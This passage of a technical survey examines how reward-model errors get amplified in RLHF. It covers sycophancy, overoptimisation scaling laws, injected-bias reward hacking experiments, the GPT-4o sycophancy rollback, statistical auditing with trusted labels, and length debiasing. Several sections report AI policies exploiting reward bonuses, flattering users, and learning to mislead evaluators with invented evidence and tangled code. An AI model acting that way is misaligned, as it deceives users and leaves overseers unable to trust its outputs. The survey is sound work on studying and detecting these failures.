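To a first approximation, training changes the average of any feature z by its covariance with the learned reward under the reference policy, divided by β. The learned reward r̂ is the true reward R plus an error e, so this covariance is Cov(R, z) + Cov(e, z). For example, training may lengthen answers partly because longer ones are better and partly because the reward model overrates them. Only the second part, Cov(e, z), is bias. It equals the coefficient from regressing e on z multiplied by the variance of z. We can therefore predict how the bias will first affect training by auditing the reference policy's responses.

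The feature can also be the error itself. Its average then changes by

[Var(e) + Cov(R, e)]/β,

which is positive unless the reward model underrates good responses strongly enough to outweigh the variance. In the example with independent normal variables, training raises both the average true reward and the average error by exactly 1/β.

### How biased raters lead to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues use this covariance to explain why training on human preferences can make a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's replies that agree with it. The covariance between agreement and the learned reward is

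p(1 − p) · (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies).

Weak training thus increases agreement whenever agreeing replies score higher on average. If 20% of replies agree and score 0.5 points higher on average than the rest, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points when β = 1.

Agreeing replies get higher learned rewards than correcting ones, on average, because of the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those preferences and there is enough data, the difference in learned reward between an agreeing reply and a correcting one equals the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing reply. If these log-odds are positive when averaged over all such pairs, the average reward difference also favours agreement.

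Weak training can reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth pair where the other reply contains an excellent correction. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −3.89 for the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so weak training reduces agreement. If no set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's average error in predicting these choices.

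Under strong training, the change in agreement depends on the average of exp(r̂/β) among agreeing and correcting replies, which a few very high scores can dominate. A few exceptionally high-scoring agreeing replies can therefore increase agreement even when correcting replies score better on average. Shapira and colleagues also note that amplification effectively disappears when the reference policy almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is close to zero, but this is safe to assume only under weak training. For example, if 0.1% of the reference policy's replies agree and each scores 0.5 points above every correcting reply, training with β = 0.1 raises agreement to about 13%.

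In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on slightly more prompts when the user challenged the model. They then divided the prompts by which kind of reply scored higher and ran best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

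Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because a score that favours agreement will select agreeing replies. But the researchers had measured the scores on replies that a different model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, so the result shows that such a measurement can predict the direction of change in another model's ordinary replies. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, though this comparison pooled all the prompts.

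### Optimising in stages

To test for bias directly, the auditor optimises against the learned reward at increasing strengths, such as best-of-N sampling with N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 or successive checkpoints of a training run. At each strength, the auditor samples responses to the same prompts, scores them with the reward model and collects trusted labels for them. The auditor then plots the average learned reward and the average trusted label against the strength of optimisation.

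The important point is where the trusted score stops rising while the learned reward continues to climb. The auditor can find it without putting the two on a common scale. A gap between the curves is not reason enough to stop optimising. In the example with independent errors, the learned reward rises twice as fast as the true reward from the start, but more selection always raises the true reward. Repeating the regression of error on features at each stage helps to identify what the policy has learned to exploit.

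Small samples make the turning point hard to locate. The highest measured score among the stages also tends to be too high, because picking the maximum favours stages whose scores were raised by chance. The winner of best-of-16 is overrated for the same reason. Scoring the chosen stage again with fresh labels corrects this. For best-of-N, labelling one large pool of responses per prompt saves labels, because the same pool can provide estimates for every smaller N.

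The labels used to measure bias must be independent of the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated if both use human approval as their signal. It also notes that the optimised policy depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so the reward model is not always the cause of a poor policy.

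Even an independent measure of success can be too coarse. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on visual rewards, found that neither a reward model's overall accuracy nor the trained policy's success rate shows whether the policy has learned to act on the wrong object. One of the reward models, Robometer, processed the task instruction but did not identify which object it named. *CriticHack* recommends testing how a reward model scores wrong-object attempts relative to the policy's other attempts. Developers who try to correct a reward also need to test it on the policy's own output, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot certify the correction.

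### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues ran the staged test at scale in 2022. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of the true reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

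The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted were

best-of-N: gold gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and then it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

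If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxy reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so KL divergence is not a consistent measure of optimisation across methods. Adding a KL penalty did not improve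 the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

These experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. If human raters' judgements differ from what the designers intended, a real reward model trained on those judgements has a further error that these experiments cannot measure.

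*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the trusted measure, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

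Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy within a divergence K of the reference policy can gain at most s·√(2K), however good its reward model. For best-of-16 this gives 1.92, close to the 1.77 that selection by the true reward achieves. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about s·√(2 log 2M) above the average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

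√(min(log M, K)).

By this formula, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. The divergence the data can support also grows only with the logarithm of M.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain log M explained 99.0%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than for the square root, although the larger proxies favoured the square root. They used neither human labels nor a trained policy, and name both as next steps.

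### When a KL penalty does not protect

A KL penalty limits how much more often a policy can produce responses that the reference policy rarely gives. How well this protects against errors in the learned reward depends on how quickly very high errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

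Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000. A new policy that produces such responses once in every thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence is only about

0.001 × log(0.001/0.00000001) ≈ 0.01.

With β = 1, the policy gains at least 10 points of reward for a penalty of 0.01. If the extreme scores are due to error, the average true reward barely changes. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

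Kwa and colleagues also prove that a smaller β can raise the true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that real reward models probably violate it.

One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for responses written by a language model looked approximately normally distributed. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings of text had heavy tails. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores on text that the language model would almost never write. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35.

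This suggests that heavy-tailed error was not a practical problem for those two models. It is weaker evidence about larger models or longer tasks. Even the tens of thousands of samples in these tests show little of the extreme tail. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to end at other policies. A cap on the reward prevents arbitrarily high scores but doesn't remove ordinary bias below the cap.

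### Dating the exploitation of a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a reward contains or when the policy starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. A language-model judge scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checked for a chosen feature, and responses with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum of the score and the bonus, and tracked the score without the bonus separately.

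They tested four features: specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. Each had one run on general instructions (VerInstruct) and one on health questions (HealthBench). The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add blessings when following general instructions or to use the format when answering health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced them by chance.

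Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed their thresholds. They did this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

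| Training data | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Onset (step) | Score on related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| General instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| General instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
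| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

All six policies scored lower than policies trained without the bonus, which scored 33.3 on the benchmark for general instructions and 47.4 on the one for health questions. Four also scored below the untrained Qwen3-4B, which scored 31.7 and 42.8. The other two, trained on health questions with bonuses for specific words and for blessings, scored slightly above it. On Arena-Hard, a general test that compares responses in pairs, some of the six policies showed almost no decline.

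Features that initially accompanied success were generally exploited sooner. The covariance formula predicts this pattern, because such a feature covaries positively with the original score as well as with the bonus. The pattern is based on only six runs, but it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. It implies that a short training run can miss a bias, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear and then did the most damage on both datasets.

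Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when instructed to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether software could identify when exploitation began without access to the bonus. Their best detector, a language-model agent that compared responses from different stages of training, was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. The score without the bonus comes from another language-model judge, so any bias in that judge remains hidden.

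### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of fixed pairs of responses in which the reward model scores the better one higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training uses the reward model only to score the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Accuracy on other text may therefore be misleading.

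*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. These findings are compatible because a benchmark can separate bad reward models from good ones and still rank the good ones poorly.

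*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides a closer comparison, using reward models both for best-of-N and for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Six of the reward models were built on versions of Tulu 8B, an open language model, and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a slightly worse policy than a reward model that scored 8.7 points lower.

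Other reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but lagged in PPO. These were either "off policy" or trained on prompts unlike those in PPO. Such mismatches may matter less in best-of-N because it only chooses among responses that the reference policy gives, while PPO can move the policy to responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. A high benchmark score is therefore reasonable evidence for using a reward model to choose among existing responses, but weaker evidence for training with it.

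### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

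The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

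Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The covariance formula shows how the changes could still increase agreement together, because the total reward's covariance with agreement is the sum of the covariances of its parts. Suppose the main reward contributes −0.10 and each of three changes adds 0.04. With only one or two of the changes, the total is still negative, so weak training reduces agreement. With all three, the total is +0.02 and agreement rises.

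OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses, and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A bias towards agreement could therefore have raised both the reward and the trial results.

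Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic rewards than labels from independent raters, because users who hold a false belief may prefer a reply that shares it. They have not tested this. OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and it includes neither the weights of the rewards nor a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal. It supports the view that user feedback contributed to the change, but cannot show by how much. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over such behaviour even when user trials looked good.

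## Correcting an average with a small trusted sample

Tracking a reward's bias through training requires estimating the average true reward at each stage, but collecting thousands of trusted labels per stage costs too much. Learned rewards are cheaper, but their average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted labels to correct the average of many learned rewards. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. Researchers now also apply it to language-model judges.

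### The estimator

The auditor scores N responses with the reward model. For n further responses, drawn at random from the same distribution, the auditor obtains both a learned reward and a trusted label on the same scale. The corrected average is

(mean of r̂ over the N responses) − (mean of r̂ − R over the n responses).

The second term estimates the average reward error, so subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate of the average true reward, however poor the reward model is. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

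Suppose the reward model and the trusted judge both mark a response 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The reward model averages 0.80 on 10,000 responses. On 200 checked responses it averages 0.79, while the trusted labels average 0.71. The corrected estimate is

0.80 − (0.79 − 0.71) = 0.72.

The corrected average is slightly above 0.71 because the checked responses scored 0.01 lower than the large sample, which suggests that they were slightly worse than usual.

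The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(r̂)/N + Var(r̂ − R)/n.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.16/200), or about 0.03, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.78. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so scoring another million responses would hardly narrow the interval. The uncorrected average of 0.80 has a standard error of only 0.004, but its interval excludes the corrected estimate.

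The gain over using the labels alone is modest here. The 200 labels have a standard error of 0.032 by themselves, and the 10,000 cheap scores reduce it to 0.029, about as much as 50 extra labels would. With a less accurate reward model, the correction could even widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the cheap scores a weight λ:

(mean of R over n) + λ · (mean of r̂ over N − mean of r̂ over n).

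A weight of 0 leaves out the reward model, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6. The estimate stays at 0.72, and the reward model's scores now help as much as roughly 90 extra labels would.

An older alternative, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, works from the judge's two error rates. Suppose that among the 200 checked responses, the reward model accepts 133 of the 142 acceptable ones and 25 of the 58 unacceptable ones. These counts match the averages above. If θ is the share of acceptable responses in the large sample, then

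0.80 = (133/142)·θ + (25/58)·(1 − θ),

which gives θ = 0.73. The standard error is about 0.047, worse than that of the labels alone, because the method divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates and so magnifies any error in them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no judgements, prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance in large samples.

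Guarantees that hold for large samples are of little use with only a dozen labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies the correction to common significance tests. It sets a minimum of 15 labels, citing earlier evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, its nine corrected tests controlled their false-alarm rates, even when the judge was both biased and noisy.

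### Labels that are not a random sample

The simple correction fails if the auditor labels some kinds of response more often than others. Suppose half of the responses are long, and the reward error averages 0.16 on long responses and zero on short ones. The average error is then 0.08. An auditor who checks 150 long responses and 50 short ones will find an average error of about 0.12, and will lower an average reward of 0.80 to 0.68 instead of 0.72.

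The doubly robust estimator allows for unequal sampling. Let x be the recorded features of a response, m(x) a prediction of its trusted label, and π(x) its chance of getting a label. Let L be 1 if it has a label and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all N responses of

m(x) + (L/π(x)) · (R − m(x)).

The prediction m(x) can be the learned reward itself. Dividing by π(x) makes each checked response stand for all the responses like it. With 5,000 long and 5,000 short responses, each checked long response counts as 33 responses and each checked short one as 100, so the estimate is again 0.72 on average.

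"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right in large samples if either π or m is right. If the auditor chose the sampling rates, π is known, so the estimate is right however biased the reward model is. If the auditor has to guess π and guesses wrong, the estimate is still right provided that m(x) equals the average true reward among responses with features x.

Every kind of response must have some chance of getting a label, and among responses with the same recorded features, that chance must not depend on how good the response is. Thumbs ratings in a chat application can easily violate the second condition, because people annoyed by an answer may be more likely to rate it. If x doesn't record what annoyed them, both π and m will be wrong.

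*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must also be independent of the labels used to correct them. A reward model trained on the 200 checked responses would make smaller errors on them than on other responses, so the correction would be too small. When labels are too scarce to set some aside, developers can use the method proposed in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). They train a predictor on part of the labels, measure its errors on the rest, and rotate the parts so that every label is used for both training and measuring errors.

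### What the correction does not change

Subtracting the same 0.08 from every score doesn't change which response wins best-of-N or which policy training produces. Developers can use the corrected average to measure how good a policy's responses are, but the correction doesn't give them a better reward to train on.

The correction becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. Suppose training raises the share of long responses from 50% to 90% and the average learned reward from 0.80 to 0.85. A developer who still subtracts 0.08 gets 0.77 and reports an improvement of 0.05. But if the error is still 0.16 on long responses and zero on short ones, it now averages 0.9 × 0.16, or about 0.14, so the true average has fallen from 0.72 to 0.71. Separate corrections for long and short responses would give the right answer here, but only until the policy began producing long responses that the reward model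 overrates by more than 0.16.

Each stage therefore needs fresh labels, and comparing two stages takes more labels than estimating one average. With 200 separate labels at each stage, the estimated difference between the stages has a standard error of about 0.04. An 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.05 would require about 1,000 labels per stage.

### How many labels a rare bias needs

If a problem affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 200 prompts contains two examples of it on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. The corrected average will still be close to the truth, since a bias this rare barely changes it. But training may later make the affected responses common.

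Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, estimates the cost of resolving such a bias. The true reward is one of two candidates, which differ only on a fraction α of prompts. Comparisons on those prompts lean one way or the other depending on which candidate is right, with a probability of ½ + ε or ½ − ε, so the learner collects T comparisons and follows the majority. The majority is misleading with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). If choosing the wrong candidate costs γ in average true reward, then reducing the expected loss to η takes

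T = log(γ/η)/(2ε²) comparisons and Q = T/α prompts.

For a bias of ε = 0.1 and a tenfold reduction, T is 2.30/0.02, or about 115. If the affected prompts are known, 115 comparisons suffice. If they make up 1% of prompts, the learner must draw about 11,500 prompts to find that many. The bound overestimates the number of comparisons needed, since by exact calculation about 40 reduce the chance of a misleading majority to 10%.

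The calculation assumes a perfect flag that identifies affected prompts as they come up. A flag that catches only half of them doubles the required number of prompts to 23,000. Without a flag, a learner who pooled comparisons from all prompts would have to detect a shift of 0.001 in the overall win rate, which takes about 1.15 million comparisons by the same formula.

The theorem shows that, without a flag, the loss after n comparisons is at least (γ/4)·exp(−nακ), where κ is about 0.081 for a bias of 0.1. Because this lower bound falls exponentially as n grows, it does not show that learning without a flag takes exponentially many samples, as claimed in the summary published with the third version, dated 15 September 2025. For a tenfold reduction in loss, the theorem rules out only budgets below about 1,130 comparisons, a limit that grows with 1/(αε²), as Gaikwad's upper bound does.

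The other assumptions are strong: that prompts arrive independently, the affected set is fixed, the bias is equally large throughout it, and comparisons on all other prompts are equally likely to go either way. The paper is a working draft with planned experiments and placeholder figures, so nobody has checked the numbers against real feedback.

The figure of 115 also requires trusted labels that favour the truly better action more than half the time. In one of Gaikwad's two cases the labels favour that action 60% of the time, and in the other only 40%. But in the proposed simulation the better action also switches between the two cases, so the labels favour the same action 60% of the time in both, and no number of labels is enough to tell which case is real.

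Even an imperfect flag can help an audit. Gaikwad suggests flagging prompts where two separately trained preference models disagree, or where an earlier audit found large errors. An auditor could label half of the flagged prompts and 1% of the rest, then use the doubly robust weights to recover the overall average.

### When the trusted judges are misled

All these corrections assume the trusted labels are correct. If a policy learns to write wrong answers that the trusted judges accept, the measured error shrinks even though the real error is growing.

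Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program. Both tasks had reference verdicts that the evaluators didn't see. Three to five people without time limits had settled the answers to the passage questions. Each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

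For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with knowledge of Python, who had ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

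| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved in any of the three. If these evaluators had supplied the trusted labels, the corrected average would have shown gains of 6 to 14 points that were almost entirely false. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

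The evaluators weren't careless, since they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. That model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

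If the bugs did not also affect the evaluation, people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the experiment still shows that optimising against a badly flawed reward can produce text that misleads careful evaluators. But it is no longer good evidence of how often this happens in a sound training run, and its percentages are a poor guide to other systems.

In a different experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common. The results do not show whether the evaluators had become worse at recognising false answers.

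Auditors can test their own judges for this by mixing some of the current policy's known wrong answers into the labelling queue at each stage of training and recording how many the judges accept. With 100 such answers per stage, a rise in the acceptance rate from 41% to 65% would be more than three times its standard error. The answers must come from the current policy, because judges who catch an older model's mistakes may miss those that training has since made more convincing.

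## Removing a named feature from the reward

To change what a policy learns, developers have to change some scores relative to others, and correcting an average does not do this. They usually name a feature that the reward model overrates and remove its influence from the score. Much of this work concerns response length.

Regressing the learned reward and the trusted label on a feature shows how much of the feature's effect to remove. If 100 extra tokens (words or parts of words) raise the learned reward by 0.5 points and the trusted label by 0.3, the correction should subtract 0.2 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting the full 0.5 would underrate longer responses by 0.3 points per 100 extra tokens.

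### Three corrections for length

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty,

r̂′(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − λ · L(y),

where L(y) is the length of the response and the developer chooses λ. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the penalty multiplies the weight of each response by exp(−λ·L(y)/β). With λ = 0.2 per 100 tokens and β = 1, a response that is 100 tokens longer than another loses 18% of its odds against it. With β = 0.1, it loses 86%.

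A fixed penalty assumes that the reward model overrates every extra token by the same amount. The bias may instead be strong between 50 and 200 tokens and absent beyond that. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore subtract a curve fitted to the data:

r̂′(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − γ · f(L(y)).

To find f at a given length, the method fits a line to the scores of the responses closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value there. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. With γ = 1, the method subtracts the whole curve, which is right only if the true reward does not vary with length on average. Developers can adjust γ where that assumption fails. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Huang and colleagues got their best results on the RewardBench benchmark with γ near 1.4, which subtracts about 40% more than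 the fitted curve.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect answers to the same questions that differ in the unwanted feature, such as concise and verbose versions of correct solutions.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record h, the list of numbers that its last layer converts into a score.
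3. Average h over the verbose answers and over the concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a difference-of-means probe.
4. Before scoring any new response, remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α · (p·h) · p.

Fein and colleagues set α = 1 in nearly all their experiments, which removes that part completely. To remove several features at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

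If the last layer is linear, so that r̂ = w·h + b, a line of algebra gives

r̂′ = r̂ − α · (w·p) · (p·h).

This is also a penalty, with the model's internal measure of verbosity, p·h, in place of the token count and w·p in place of λ. With α = 1, the verbose and concise answers used to build the probe get exactly equal average scores, because their average values of h differ only along p. Since this result is guaranteed, only results on other answers are evidence that the method works.

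The training pairs partly protect this method from removing too much. Both versions of a solution reach the same correct answer, which is a reason to treat a difference in their scores as bias. But p captures everything the rewriter changed, including any mistakes it made while padding the solution.

In Fein and colleagues' own tests on school mathematics, the correction significantly reduced the old DeBERTa model's preference for verbose answers and the newer models' preference for concise ones. It did not lower accuracy on the concise answers, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2.

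After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", all five reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where they didn't. Equalising the average scores of hedged and direct answers doesn't guarantee this pattern, so the reward models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the general penalty for hedging had hidden.

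Removing one direction worked poorly on sycophancy and on preferences for particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues call these high-complexity biases, in contrast to low-complexity ones such as length. The label describes how well the correction worked but does not explain the result.

Other methods change how the reward model is trained. RRM adds training examples in which a response written for a different prompt always loses, so a response cannot win on general polish alone. CROME adds examples that vary the qualities a good answer should have. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. A large reconstruction error s suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt. They then fit r̂ + k·s to the human preferences,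 so the learned reward r̂ is roughly the usual score minus k·s.

On RewardBench, this raised accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder ranked an original response above a stylistically altered version 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at identifying which of two responses people preferred. The decoder therefore adds information that the preference labels lack. It treats a proper refusal of a dangerous request as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

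### When the correlation disappears and the bias remains

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the fitted curve and the probe on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used. For the curve, they followed the original implementation and set γ = 1 rather than tuning it for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth are the first two authors on both papers, so the re-test of the probe is not independent.

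On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the curve reduced the absolute correlation between length and score over all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five reward models. But correlations remained among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare. The table also shows how often a judge preferred the response picked with the corrected reward to the one picked with the original reward, after an adjustment for length.

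| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After curve | After probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

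With the curve, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger correlation than before.

The overall correlation between length and score can vanish while the correlation within prompts grows. In a small example, one prompt is a quick question and the other asks for an essay. The essay responses are longer and score higher, but within each prompt the longer response scores only 0.1 higher.

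| Prompt | Length (words) | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Quick question | 200 | 1.1 | −0.54 |
| Essay | 300 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| Essay | 400 | 3.1 | −0.18 |

A straight line through all four points rises by 0.82 points per 100 words. Subtracting it reduces the overall correlation with length from 0.92 to zero. On both prompts, the longer response led by 0.1 before the subtraction, and the shorter one leads by 0.72 after it. Most of the slope came from the difference between the two prompts, which does not affect training and may only reflect the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

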